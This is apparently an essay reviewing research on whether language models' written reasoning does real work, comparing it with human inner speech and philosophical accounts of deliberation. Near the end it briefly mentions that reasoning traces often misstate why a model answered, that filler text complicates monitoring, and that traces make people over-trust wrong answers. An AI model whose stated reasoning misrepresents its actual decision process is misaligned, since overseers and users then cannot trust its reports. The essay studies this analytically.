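In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found clear gains from reasoning on simple factual questions in three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. These questions have no obvious steps, so reasoning should help little if it only stores the results of steps.

One experiment tested whether added computation alone could explain why reasoning helps with factual questions. It replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode doesn't account for the whole gain.

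Elsewhere the paper reports 27.9% and 56.9% for ordinary reasoning. If those figures cover the same questions, the dummy text recovered 77% and 87% of the gain, far more than filler recovered on competition maths. Some of that recovered gain may still come from the reasoning mode itself.

Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the benefit to content. Their main measure gives more weight to whether the model finds the right answer at least once in many attempts, and on that measure dummy text scored well below real reasoning. They also extracted the facts from each reasoning chain, removed statements that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning off. These facts helped more than dummy text of similar length. For example, the model first answered wrongly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly when given a list of the first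 nine.

False facts in the written reasoning made a right answer less likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question.

Reasoning seems to help most when a fact is hard to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning added 20.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. In models optimized for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but failed to give directly, and only 5–15% of those they had not stored.

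Cueing may also play a part in recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models reason better on trivia questions when the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for maths or code. It also shows that reinforcement learning can teach them to search their memory better.

### When the answer is already there

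In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early they could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used three methods: reading the model's activations with a probe, stopping the model and making it answer, and giving the text so far to another model and asking whether the first model had reached a conclusion.

On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed a choice. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90%. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and gradually became more accurate as the model wrote.

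This agrees with the small gains that Sprague and colleagues found on MMLU questions without calculations. But easy and hard questions differed less for GPT-OSS than for DeepSeek-R1, and even hard questions didn't need all of the reasoning text. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident enough kept 97% of its accuracy while using 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and 50% fewer on GPQA-Diamond.

The need for written reasoning also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Even symbolic tasks may gain nothing from written reasoning if the model can already do them. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored about the same with and without reasoning on four character-level tasks it had nearly mastered, and that Qwen3.6-27B did better without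 reasoning when given one solved example.

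## What speech does for human thinking

People also talk to themselves, aloud or silently, and psychologists have asked whether this helps them think. The possible answers resemble those for a chain of thought. The words may carry useful information, talking may give a person more time, or it may direct attention to the right thing at the right moment. Talking to oneself may also make no difference.

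### Speech turned inward

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, argued that inner speech begins as conversation. For example, a parent helping with a jigsaw asks where the blue piece goes. The child later asks the same question aloud when playing alone, and eventually asks it silently. *Stop, look, listen*, a paper about people who hear voices, links this origin to how inner speech can include more than one point of view. *The Self Course* explains that Vygotsky thought talking to themselves helped children control their own behavior, while Jean Piaget thought it was a sign of immature thinking.

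In Vygotsky's account, the meaning of the words matters, but the words are often reminders or instructions, so they are closer to cues than to stored results. Watching children talk while they work can't show whether the talk helps, because they may talk more when a task is hard, just as models write more on hard problems.

Psychologists can test this with articulatory suppression, in which a person repeats a word or a few letters throughout a task, making it hard to say anything else inwardly. The repetition is the human counterpart of filler tokens because it contains no information about the task.

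Emerson and Miyake used this method in 2003 to study task switching. Their participants did simple arithmetic, sometimes alternating between addition and subtraction. Alternating slowed them down, and much more so when they had to keep repeating letters. Tapping a foot did not have the same effect, so having a second task could not by itself explain the extra slowdown. The effect of repeating letters also depended on the kind of cue that showed which operation came next. Emerson and Miyake concluded that people remind themselves of the next operation by naming it silently. Saying "minus" helps people remember to subtract but doesn't help them calculate the answer.

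*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews several other experiments that compare a verbal distraction with a nonverbal one. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers tell two blues apart faster when the shades have different names. They lose this advantage during a verbal task but not during a spatial one. In another experiment, disoriented adults had to find their bearings in a room. They could normally combine the shape of the room with the color of a wall, but not while repeating speech as they heard it. They could still combine the two while clapping a rhythm.

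Blocking inner speech can also weaken self-control. *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* cites an experiment by Tullett and Inzlicht in which people had to respond to some signals but not others. They responded more impulsively while repeating a word, which blocks inner speech.

### Reasoning with little language

Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still do arithmetic and algebra and work out what others are thinking. In 2024, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argued from such cases, and from brain imaging, that language is mainly a tool for communication. Xie and Alanwar also describe three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain who had severe trouble with grammar but could still calculate.

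These cases show that some reasoning is possible without much grammar or speech. They are weaker evidence about inner speech, because a person who can't speak fluently may still hear words inwardly. In the small pilot study *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants reported using inner speech often, though their aphasia may have been milder than in the cases Fedorenko and colleagues rely on. People with aphasia also usually learned arithmetic through language before their injury, so language might be needed to acquire a skill but not to use it. Similarly, the maze model Dualformer benefited from training on search traces even when it wrote none.

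Number words help people keep an exact quantity available after the objects are out of sight. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words, can match one set of objects to another without error, even when the sets are large, but they make mistakes when they have to remember the quantity. Using a number word to remember a quantity is the closest human parallel to a model writing "3" after a subtraction.

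Inner speech also varies among healthy adults. In a 2024 study, Nedergaard and Lupyan tested 93 people, about half of whom said they had little inner speech. Those with little inner speech did worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhyme. They did as well as the others on task switching, which is surprising given Emerson and Miyake's result. People who seldom talk to themselves may have found other reminders, such as tapping a different finger for each task. Articulatory suppression blocks inner speech without giving people time to find a substitute, so studies that use it may overstate how much people need inner speech.

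### Thinking aloud and explaining

Besides blocking speech, psychologists have tested the effect of adding it by asking people to talk while they solve problems. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon proposed that talking should leave people's thinking unchanged if they only voice what they are already attending to, but should change it if they have to report something they would not otherwise attend to.

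Someone multiplying 36 by 24 on paper might say "6 times 4 is 24, carry the 2", which puts into words a thought they need anyway. If they also explain why the 2 moves to the next column, they need a further thought, which may help or hinder them.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this proposal in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked with people who worked silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed significantly better than the silent groups. Both kinds of talk tended to slow people down, so taking longer did not by itself make them more accurate.

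The near-zero result measures only the effect of saying thoughts aloud. The silent groups could still use inner speech, so the silent and speaking groups may have relied on much the same words. *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* cites studies in which thinking aloud improved problem solving and reading comprehension, and attributes the gains to better focus and to following one's own instructions. These gains would be consistent with Ericsson and Simon's proposal if the participants had to plan or explain as they spoke.

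Michelene Chi's research on self-explanation gives clearer evidence that the content of speech can help. In a 1994 experiment, Chi and colleagues had 24 eighth-graders read a text about blood circulation. Fourteen explained each sentence to themselves, and the other ten read the text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the explainers and 22 among the rereaders. A student who reads that a wall divides the heart into two sides may work out something the text doesn't state, that the wall keeps two streams of blood from mixing.

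The second reading partly controlled for time, but the explainers still spent longer on the text. What they said seems to have mattered too. Those who gave the most explanations all ended up with a correct picture of the circulation, while many of the others did not. This is only a correlation, and students who understand more may also have more to explain.

### Describing a face

Speech can also do harm when words capture the wrong information. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Half then wrote a description of the robber, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Both groups spent their time writing, so the difference came from what they wrote.

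Later studies found smaller effects, averaging about 12 points, and even that average was probably too high, because positive results are easier to publish. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, with Schooler's help and the original video. Participants watched the robbery for 44 seconds, then wrote for five minutes about either the robber or countries and their capitals. After a 20-minute crossword, they saw eight faces and could pick one or say that the robber wasn't among them.

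One laboratory then noticed that the tasks were in the wrong order. In the experiment the organizers meant to copy, the filler task came before the description. Twenty-two of the laboratories reran the study with the order reversed.

| Order of events | Laboratories | Drop in correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Video, description, 20-minute crossword, lineup | 31 | 4 points |
| Video, 20-minute crossword, description, lineup | 22 | 16 points |

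The organizers decided on the second study before analyzing the first, so they weren't looking for a more favorable result. The effect is real, but it depends heavily on timing. If describing a face permanently replaced the memory of it, a 20-minute wait before the lineup shouldn't reduce the effect. Writing the description may instead temporarily lead people to compare separate features. However, reversing the order also meant that people in the second study described the robber from an older memory, so their descriptions may have been less accurate.

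The lineup also always included the robber. Someone who had struggled to describe him might have become more cautious and said he wasn't there. A lineup without him would have helped distinguish caution from poor recognition.

### Six human failures tried on models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used results like this one to look for tasks on which a chain of thought lowers a model's accuracy. They chose six tasks on which people had done worse when thinking in words, wrote many new versions of each, and tested models with and without written reasoning. They expected written reasoning to hurt models too where the harm to people came from the limits of language, but not where it came from limits that only people have. The table gives results for the three models that took all six tests, first without written reasoning and then with it.

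| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up grammars (% correct) | 87.5 → 64.4 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 70.7 → 62.7 |
| Matching faces (% correct) | 64.0 → 51.2 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 44.0 → 29.6 |
| Labels with exceptions (rounds needed to learn them) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Spotting contradictions (% correct, largest set) | 53.2 → 93.9 | 65.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 58.8 |
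| Tilting cups (% correct) | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Choosing an apartment (% correct, average of three levels) | 61 → 63 | 64 → 76 | 55 → 64 |

Written reasoning also hurt models on the first three tasks. In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether another string followed them. The wrong strings differed from a correct one by a single letter. People can often sort such strings without being able to state the rules, and in some studies they do worse when they try to work out the rules in words. Written reasoning lowered most models' scores on this task, though by only about 2 points in three of the four Llama models.

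The largest reported drop, 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on a tenth of the problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on them with direct answers. Liu and colleagues compared the two because they couldn't switch off o1-preview's reasoning. With written reasoning, GPT-4o scored 62.5% on what appears to be the same subset. This 31.5-point drop within one model is better evidence that the reasoning lowered the score.

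Answering directly may work better here because the model can compare the new string with all 15 examples in parallel. If it writes down a rule first, its answer may depend on that rule even if the rule is wrong. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they had no filler condition to check whether extra text alone would lower the scores.

In the face task, a model saw one face and had to find the same person among five other faces. All the people shared seven described features, including age group, eye color and hair length, so an ordinary description could not tell them apart. Reasoning lowered scores in all six models tested, though one model's drop could have been due to chance. Two of the models scored below the 20% expected from guessing even without reasoning, so their results are weak evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing a face depends more on how its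 features are arranged than on the individual features, while people tend to describe the features one at a time.

The models still had access to the first picture, whereas the people in the robbery experiment had to remember the face. A model's description can't have damaged its memory in the same way, but it could still have made the model rely more on the words and less on the picture.

The third task was to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the license plate identified each vehicle. GPT-4o learned all ten labels by the second or third round when it answered directly, but stayed at about eight, the number the simple rule gets right, when it reasoned in writing. People who explain the labels to themselves also rely too much on such rules. Explanation helped Chi's students because their text had a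 sound general pattern, but it can hurt when the exceptions are arbitrary. When Liu and colleagues told the models to match license plates, written reasoning did as well as direct answers, so the harm came from what the models usually wrote rather than from writing itself.

### Tasks on which the harm did not carry over

People become worse at spotting a contradiction after they try to explain how both statements could be true. When models reasoned before answering, GPT-4o improved by about 40 points on the two larger sets of such problems, and Llama 3.1 70B improved by 26 to 32. Liu and colleagues point out that the human participants had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of it. But Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had some of the best scores when answering directly, got worse on both sets by 4 to 8 points.

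In the cup task, people judge how much water to pour into a glass so that it will spill at the same angle as another glass. They do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they reason in words. Written reasoning did not significantly change the performance of any of the five models. Models probably lack the physical intuition that people stop using when they reason in words, so the switch to words harms them less.

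The apartment task comes from a 2004 study by Dijksterhuis. People saw 48 facts about four apartments, each fact for four seconds, and then chose better after a distraction than after deliberating. The models could read all the facts while they reasoned, and most models benefited from adding up the good and bad points. Llama 3.1 70B fell from about 43% to 10%, mainly because it often failed to give an answer. The human result is doubtful because a much larger replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015 found no advantage for distraction. A model that does not show the effect may therefore be no different from people.

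Liu and colleagues also tested whether choosing tasks by human failures finds losses better than chance does. They compared their 50 results with 378 published comparisons that Sprague and colleagues had collected. In 100,000 random samples of 50 from that collection, none had as large an average loss, and only 11 had as many losses. This test makes the method look more certain than it is, because it counts several models failing at the same grammar task as separate results. The 50 results come from only six tasks, three of which showed the predicted harm.

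### What newer models do

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since tried newer models on related tasks, but not on the same six. *SyntaxBench* found that reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes. That task also involves strings of letters, but its rule is easy to state, so it is a poor substitute for a task with a hidden grammar.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) gives better evidence about descriptions of pictures. Models answered questions such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. Written reasoning significantly lowered accuracy for six of the eight open-weight models in the main test, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it for one. In one part of the test, the front shape was always larger, which made direct answers easier. When that part is excluded, three models did worse with written reasoning and one did better.

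Unlike Liu and colleagues, Zhang also tested neutral filler text, which was as long as the reasoning and placed in a separate turn before the answer. With this filler, all eight models scored within 2.3 points of their scores when answering directly. Listing capitals was the equivalent control in the robbery experiment, and it had the same result. Since the filler did little harm, most of the harm came from the content of the models' reasoning.

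Zhang then tested whether the models still used the picture after describing it. The test used 151 photographs in which one object was to the left or right of another, so mirroring a photograph reversed the correct answer. Mirroring shifted the direct answers of seven models by 69.6 points on average, where 100 would mean the answer always followed the picture. When the models could also see their own earlier reasoning, without its conclusion, the shift was only 3.4 points. In 125 cases that reasoning had described the original photograph wrongly, and the models never used the picture to correct it.

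Zhang examined 3,014 questions that the seven models answered correctly without reasoning and incorrectly with it. In 57% of them, the last relation the model wrote was false, and in another 24%, the relation was true but the conclusion didn't follow from it. For example, a model might write that F is in front of K and then deny that K is behind F.

The strongest commercial models didn't share this weakness. On a harder set of overlapping shapes, written reasoning changed the scores of six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, by between −1.6 and +1.9 points. When the picture contradicted their own earlier description, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and a version of Gemini 4 answered from the picture. The other three, which Zhang ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, answered from the description. These results don't show how the newest models would do on faces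 or hidden grammars, but they do make the older results an unreliable guide to those models.

### Computing in silence

People go on thinking when they are silent, which is an important limit on comparing them with models. Someone who pauses for ten seconds before answering can work through several steps, each building on the one before. A model computes only as it processes tokens, so a ten-second wait between two tokens adds no computation.

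Giving a model filler tokens is almost the opposite of articulatory suppression, in which a person repeats a word to occupy their speech while the rest of the brain keeps working. Articulatory suppression shows what people lose without inner speech. Experiments with filler tokens, such as dots, test how much a transformer gains from extra positions at which to compute when it has no useful words there. A person's silent pause is closer to the extra loops of a looped transformer, or to Coconut's continuous thoughts, because these add steps in sequence without any words.

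People in a silent comparison group can still use inner speech, or think without words, for as long as the task allows, whereas a model that answers directly has only one pass through its layers before it begins its answer. Thinking aloud may therefore add nothing for people, because they have already done the thinking, while a model can do much of its computation as it writes.

Even the commercial models that corrected their own descriptions may have needed tokens to do so. In one of Zhang's examples, Claude Opus 5.5 corrected its earlier description after seeing the changed picture. It produced 196 tokens of reasoning that the user could not see, then gave a short answer.

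## What each result implies for calling the text deliberation

Deliberation is weighing considerations to settle a question, so that the conclusion depends on their content. Most of the experiments so far asked models for a sum, a path or a fact. People also deliberate about what to do, and many philosophers define practical reasoning as this kind of deliberation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*.

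Suppose a patient had a blood test on Friday and wants to discuss the results with a doctor. The results take three working days. Her usual doctor is free on Tuesday, and a colleague is free on Thursday. A language model that books appointments writes that she would rather see her usual doctor, but that the results will arrive on Wednesday and a visit without them would be pointless. It then books the colleague for Thursday. The text reads like deliberation, but the model might have chosen Thursday without writing it, and philosophers disagree about what else a process needs to count as reasoning.

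### Four accounts of reasoning

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief cause the action and together make sense of it. As Schlosser explains in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, the desire and belief must also cause the action "in the right way", because one thought can set off another without any reasoning. In *Responses*, Broome (2016) gives the example of someone who sees the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop and suddenly remembers that a building once stood there. A model's text could also cause its choice in the wrong way. If "Thursday" appears five times, the repetition alone may make it a more likely answer.

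Schlosser objects that Davidson's account can't explain weighing, since people don't always want most what they judge to be best. On Schlosser's own view, acting for a reason means taking something as a reason, which doesn't require deliberation. Someone who picks up an umbrella out of habit, because there are thick clouds, still acts for a reason.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, sets a similar condition for reasoning from beliefs to a conclusion. The thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it partly because of that, though this can be tacit in quick everyday inferences. One example is a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, then thinks there is so much suffering in the world. His second thought depends on the content of the first, but he doesn't treat the first as a reason for it. Boghossian also requires that we can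 hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly. This rules out machines, because we hold their designers, builders or users responsible instead.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, propose a weaker requirement. In their view, a system implicitly takes its premises to support its conclusion if rules built into its architecture guide the step from one language-like mental representation to another. A language model does not clearly meet this requirement, because its language-like text lies outside the network and the activations inside may not be language-like. Its rules also come mostly from training rather than from its architecture.

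Broome defines reasoning as following a rule that operates on the contents of beliefs, intentions and other attitudes. A reasoner follows a rule, rather than merely behaving regularly, only if the answer seems right to them and they recognize that it could be wrong and that checking it would make sense. The right answer by the reasoner's own rule is the one they would reach most often over repeated attempts. Broome (2012) adds that most people can answer 68 + 57 only by calculating, and that this activity distinguishes their answer from one that the question merely causes.

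Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder point out that deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. If acting for a reason always required deliberation, people would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. Some thinking and acting for reasons must therefore happen without deliberation. They regard deliberation as a valuable tool that people need only some of the time. Any view on which models reason only in text risks a similar regress. A model can write a sentence before it answers, but it doesn't write another sentence before choosing each word of the first, so its layers have to make those choices directly.

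Experiments on tokens can test part of Davidson's account by showing whether the text causes the answer, and whether it does so through its meaning or through something like repetition. Sampling many answers can reveal whether a model has the stable dispositions that Broome describes. But no experiment on tokens can establish that a model takes its premises to support its conclusion in Boghossian's sense, and whether to hold the model responsible isn't an experimental question. An experiment can still count against calling a particular text deliberation, because a choice is unlikely to rest on stated reasons that make no difference to it. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, a model that answers well without writing anything may still have responded to reasons.

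### Where the deliberation could be

The table gives the most that each kind of result would support if it held for the model in question.

| Result | Deliberation in the text? | Deliberation in the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Filler does as well as written reasoning | No, since filler states no considerations | Possible, but needs separate evidence |
| Words matter but their order does not | The text may supply the considerations | Likely, if the model still has to combine them |
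| Mismatched training traces work as well as correct ones | No, since the text concerns another problem | Unknown |
| Only correct steps in sequence work | Yes, if the steps are considerations | Yes, since the layers derive each step from earlier ones |

Pfau and colleagues' small model did as well with dots as with written reasoning. If dots worked equally well for the appointments, the model might represent at the dots' positions that the results arrive on Wednesday. To show that the model was using this representation, an experimenter would have to change the day it represents to Monday and see the choice move toward Tuesday. Brauer and colleagues ran a similar test by transplanting the contents of filler positions between problems, but their problems required recall and arithmetic rather than weighing options. If the dots help only through a general shift in the model's state, they are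 not evidence of deliberation in the text or in the model's internal computation.

An unchanged answer after shuffling is weaker evidence against deliberation than it seems, because a list of pros and cons has no correct order. The patient's preference for her usual doctor favors Tuesday whether it comes first or last. If the model still has to combine the considerations when it reads them, the weighing happens in its activations, with the text as input. But if the text includes "Book Thursday", the model may just copy that. Shuffling the finished text also doesn't test whether order mattered while the model was writing it. The model may have needed to work through the Wednesday option before it could reject Tuesday.

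A model trained on mismatched traces might write a careful comparison of two flights for another customer and then book the right appointment. That text could not be deliberation about the appointments, however sensible it was. Accuracy alone can't show whether the good choice came from computation in the activations or from an association learned in training.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) contrast such traces with a person's scratchpad, where each written step is a key part of the input to the next. They doubt that a trace is reliable evidence of reasoning, because models can do well after training on invalid or nonsensical traces. That result is a good reason not to trust a trace on its appearance alone, though mismatched traces gave no benefit in the pretrained Qwen3-8B.

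The best evidence for deliberation in the text is a result showing that the model reaches the right answer only through correct steps in sequence. The layers then have to read each step to produce the next, so the work depends on both the text and the activations. But long division also has this property, as does Li and colleagues' theoretical construction, in which a transformer writes a 0 or 1 for each logic gate. Those gate values aren't considerations, so dependence on sequence isn't sufficient for deliberation. The list of pros and cons shows that it isn't necessary either.

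### Testing the choice of appointment

An experimenter could test whether the model uses its text about the appointments by deleting the final decision, changing one thing in the remaining text, and having the model choose immediately. The table lists the choices we would expect if the model weighs what the text states.

| Change to the text | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| None | Thursday |
| Results arrive on "Monday", not "Wednesday" | Tuesday |
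| "Wednesday" becomes "the day after Tuesday" | Thursday |
| The three statements change places | Thursday |
| A visit without results is "slightly less useful", not "pointless" | Tuesday more often |
| Dots replace the text | Same as a direct answer, unless the dots help |

Changing "pointless" to "slightly less useful" comes closest to testing whether the model weighs considerations, because it keeps every date the same and alters only how much one consideration counts. A model that just rejects any date before the results would still choose Thursday, but one that weighs the benefit of having the results against the patient's preference should choose Tuesday more often.

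After the text is changed to say Monday, the model can still work out Thursday from the date of the blood test in the prompt. If it still answers Thursday, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text and corrected the mistake. The experimenter can delete the date from the prompt and run the model again, so that only the text states when the results arrive. This shows whether the model can use the text, but not whether it would have relied on it when the prompt included the date.

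Repeated sampling lets us apply Broome's test. If the model books Thursday in 90 of 100 attempts, Thursday is its stable answer, and the ten Tuesday bookings may be slips by its own standard. However, a model that always preferred the later date would be just as stable, so stability is evidence of rule-following only when combined with the edits.

A current model would probably choose Thursday without writing anything first, since the choice is easy. Any deliberation in the text would then be unnecessary, but the direct choice could still respond to reasons, as Arpaly and Schroeder's view allows. The experimenter could test this by changing the prompt instead of the text. If the blood test had been on the previous Wednesday, the results would arrive on Monday, and a direct answer that responds to the dates should change to Tuesday.

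### Whether "content or computation" is a false choice

Critics may object that content can't be an alternative to computation, because content has effects only through computation. On this view, the meaning of "Wednesday" can influence the choice only through the numbers that a transformer computes, just as meanings in a person's brain can act only through its neurons.

These experiments test whether changing the meaning of the reasoning text alters the answer more than changing its wording does. Content can matter in this sense even though meaning doesn't act as a separate force.

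Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes a measure that makes this comparison exact, although for a different purpose. It is the distance between a model's answer probabilities before and after a change to the text:

distance = ½ × Σ |P(answer | original text) − P(answer | changed text)|, summed over the possible answers

Suppose the model chooses Thursday with probability 0.90 after the original text and 0.87 after a paraphrase. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03. If changing "Wednesday" to "Monday" in the original text lowers the probability of Thursday to 0.20, the distance is 0.70. In this invented example, the model's choice depends far more on the text's meaning than on its wording.

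Højer would not call this reasoning, because training makes a model match patterns in its data, and nothing forces it to treat logically equivalent texts alike. Højer therefore prefers "inference" in its statistical sense. This choice is confusing because Boghossian uses the same word for something more demanding.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a related argument, that a model does nothing more than predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. They argue that the training objective doesn't fully describe what a trained model can do, so its abilities have to be studied directly. Højer is right that nothing guarantees consistency, but people also make logical errors, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't by itself show that a system doesn't reason.

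Boghossian's gloomy man is a harder problem for the counterfactual definition, because he meets it without reasoning. He thinks about suffering after thinking that he is having fun, but might not if he thought he was bored instead. His second thought depends on the content of the first, but he doesn't infer one from the other. A result of this kind can therefore show that content matters without showing that the model reasons.

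Millière and Buckner use a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A content-specific process links particular inputs to particular outputs, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat", while a non-content-specific process applies the same procedure to any suitable input. The gloomy man has one fixed link, but a model that chooses well for any dates, doctors and kinds of test probably has a general procedure.

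There is evidence that a transformer can learn such a procedure. One model, trained to trace variables through short programs, began with shallow shortcuts and later developed a mechanism that worked for any variables and values. The evidence is less clear for models trained on ordinary text. They can develop a general circuit for syllogisms, but knowledge about the world can override it when a valid conclusion is hard to believe. People show a similar bias. None of this would satisfy Boghossian, but it would meet most requirements of less demanding accounts.

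### Shopping lists and inner speech

Shuffled reasoning may help in the way a shopping list does, since a list works in any order and the shopper would do worse without it. This comparison is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the shuffling experiments that the words were useless, but it doesn't show that reading the words amounts to deliberation. A shopper following a list has mostly finished deliberating, because the decisions about what to buy came earlier, perhaps when someone worked out from a recipe that they needed six eggs.

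The comparison also suggests that text can be an external part of thinking. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* summarizes a 1998 account by the philosopher Andy Clark of how language extends what a brain can do. Clark says language helps people remember, simplifies what they have to deal with, and lets them follow plans without deliberating at every step. It also passes on other people's solutions, directs attention, and gives people something they can rearrange and revise.

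A shopping list mainly helps memory, so shuffling it does little harm. When the model writes "Wednesday" after counting three working days, the next step can use that result, so the text is closer to working material than a list is. In either case, the text can be a useful part of thinking, even though the network has to read it and compute what follows.

Buckner proposes treating language models as the inner speech of a larger system. In this view, a language model alone is a poor candidate for an agent because it lacks lasting memories and stable goals and may switch between opposite opinions when a user pushes back. When the model is combined with other components, its text can help coordinate them. Buckner describes a Google robot in which one component described the scene, another reported whether an action had succeeded, and a language model planned the next step, all adding to the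 same text. When a block was too heavy to lift and the text included a hint about the cause, the model proposed finding a lighter block.

In a robot that uses a language model, the text has to mean something outside the model, because it describes real objects and leads to real movements. That makes it a better candidate for deliberation than a reasoning trace that only has to precede a correct answer. But the deliberation would belong to the whole system, because seeing a block and trying to lift it require more than text.

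Buckner also describes Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model writes several possible steps, judges them and continues from the best. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The method solved 74% of these problems, compared with 7.3% for GPT-4 alone. Comparing alternatives before choosing resembles deliberation more than following a single chain of reasoning does. But the method uses far more computation, so the gain doesn't show how much the content of the steps contributed.

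### Whether to call the tokens thoughts

Kambhampati and colleagues argue against calling intermediate tokens thoughts or reasoning, though they accept that the tokens help the model and that some may be meaningful to people. They argue that users can't rely on this meaning to judge an answer, because it may come from imitating human text in the training data. They exempt requests to outside tools, which the tool must be able to interpret. If the appointment model sends "Thursday" to the clinic's booking system, that word has a meaning outside the model, whether or not the preceding text does.

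Their most practical finding is that people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong, if they also saw a reasoning trace or a summary of one. In another of their studies, long traces from DeepSeek-R1 were the most useful for training other models but the hardest for people to follow. A patient who reads the model's explanation for choosing Thursday may therefore trust the booking more than the explanation justifies.

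Their argument about the word "aha" is weaker. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes it as if it had just realized something. They reply that the model has no internal state that could have changed, since the next pass differs from the previous one only by the added token. But the same is true when a model writes "3" after a subtraction, and that token can matter a great deal. The pass that produced "aha" might also have detected a mistake. The word alone doesn't show that it did, so an experimenter would have to look for evidence in the activations or test whether removing "aha" changes what follows.

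Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend nearly the opposite use of the word. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. They argue that a model can do this by imitating how people think aloud, even if it doesn't understand what it writes. People also use rules of thumb they learned by imitation and can't explain. Kempt and Lavie admit that such reasoning is brittle and prone to errors of common sense.

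Kempt and Lavie's case is strongest for calculation, because a model that correctly imitates the steps of an addition gets the actual sum. It is weaker for a model that writes out a search of the wrong maze and then solves the right one, because the imitated reasoning doesn't produce the solution. They emphasize that reasoning models gain information from their own output, so their view also seems to need evidence that the model uses what it writes. They mention that filler can replace written reasoning on some tasks, but treat this mainly as a problem for monitoring models.

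In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) asks how to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. These attitudes matter for deliberation because the same words can express different ones. "She sees her usual doctor on Tuesday" could be a goal, a prediction or a possibility the model is considering. Broome makes a similar point about people. Someone who intends to raise money for famine relief may reason from that intention to an intention to run a sponsored marathon, but would not normally do so if they merely believed they would raise the money.

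Chalmers avoids the question of whether machines have minds by allowing for generalized attitudes. Even a thermostat can have such attitudes when it represents the current temperature and aims for a different one. On this view, the appointment model could have goals and representations without human beliefs or desires.

Chalmers calls a chain of thought "pre-interpreted" because it already consists of sentences that people can read. At best, it could serve as a log of the model's attitudes, but it is often inaccurate about why the model gave an answer and likely to leave out important attitudes. Probes can find some information in the activations without relying on the model's own account, but most test for facts that researchers choose in advance, and they don't obviously extend to goals.

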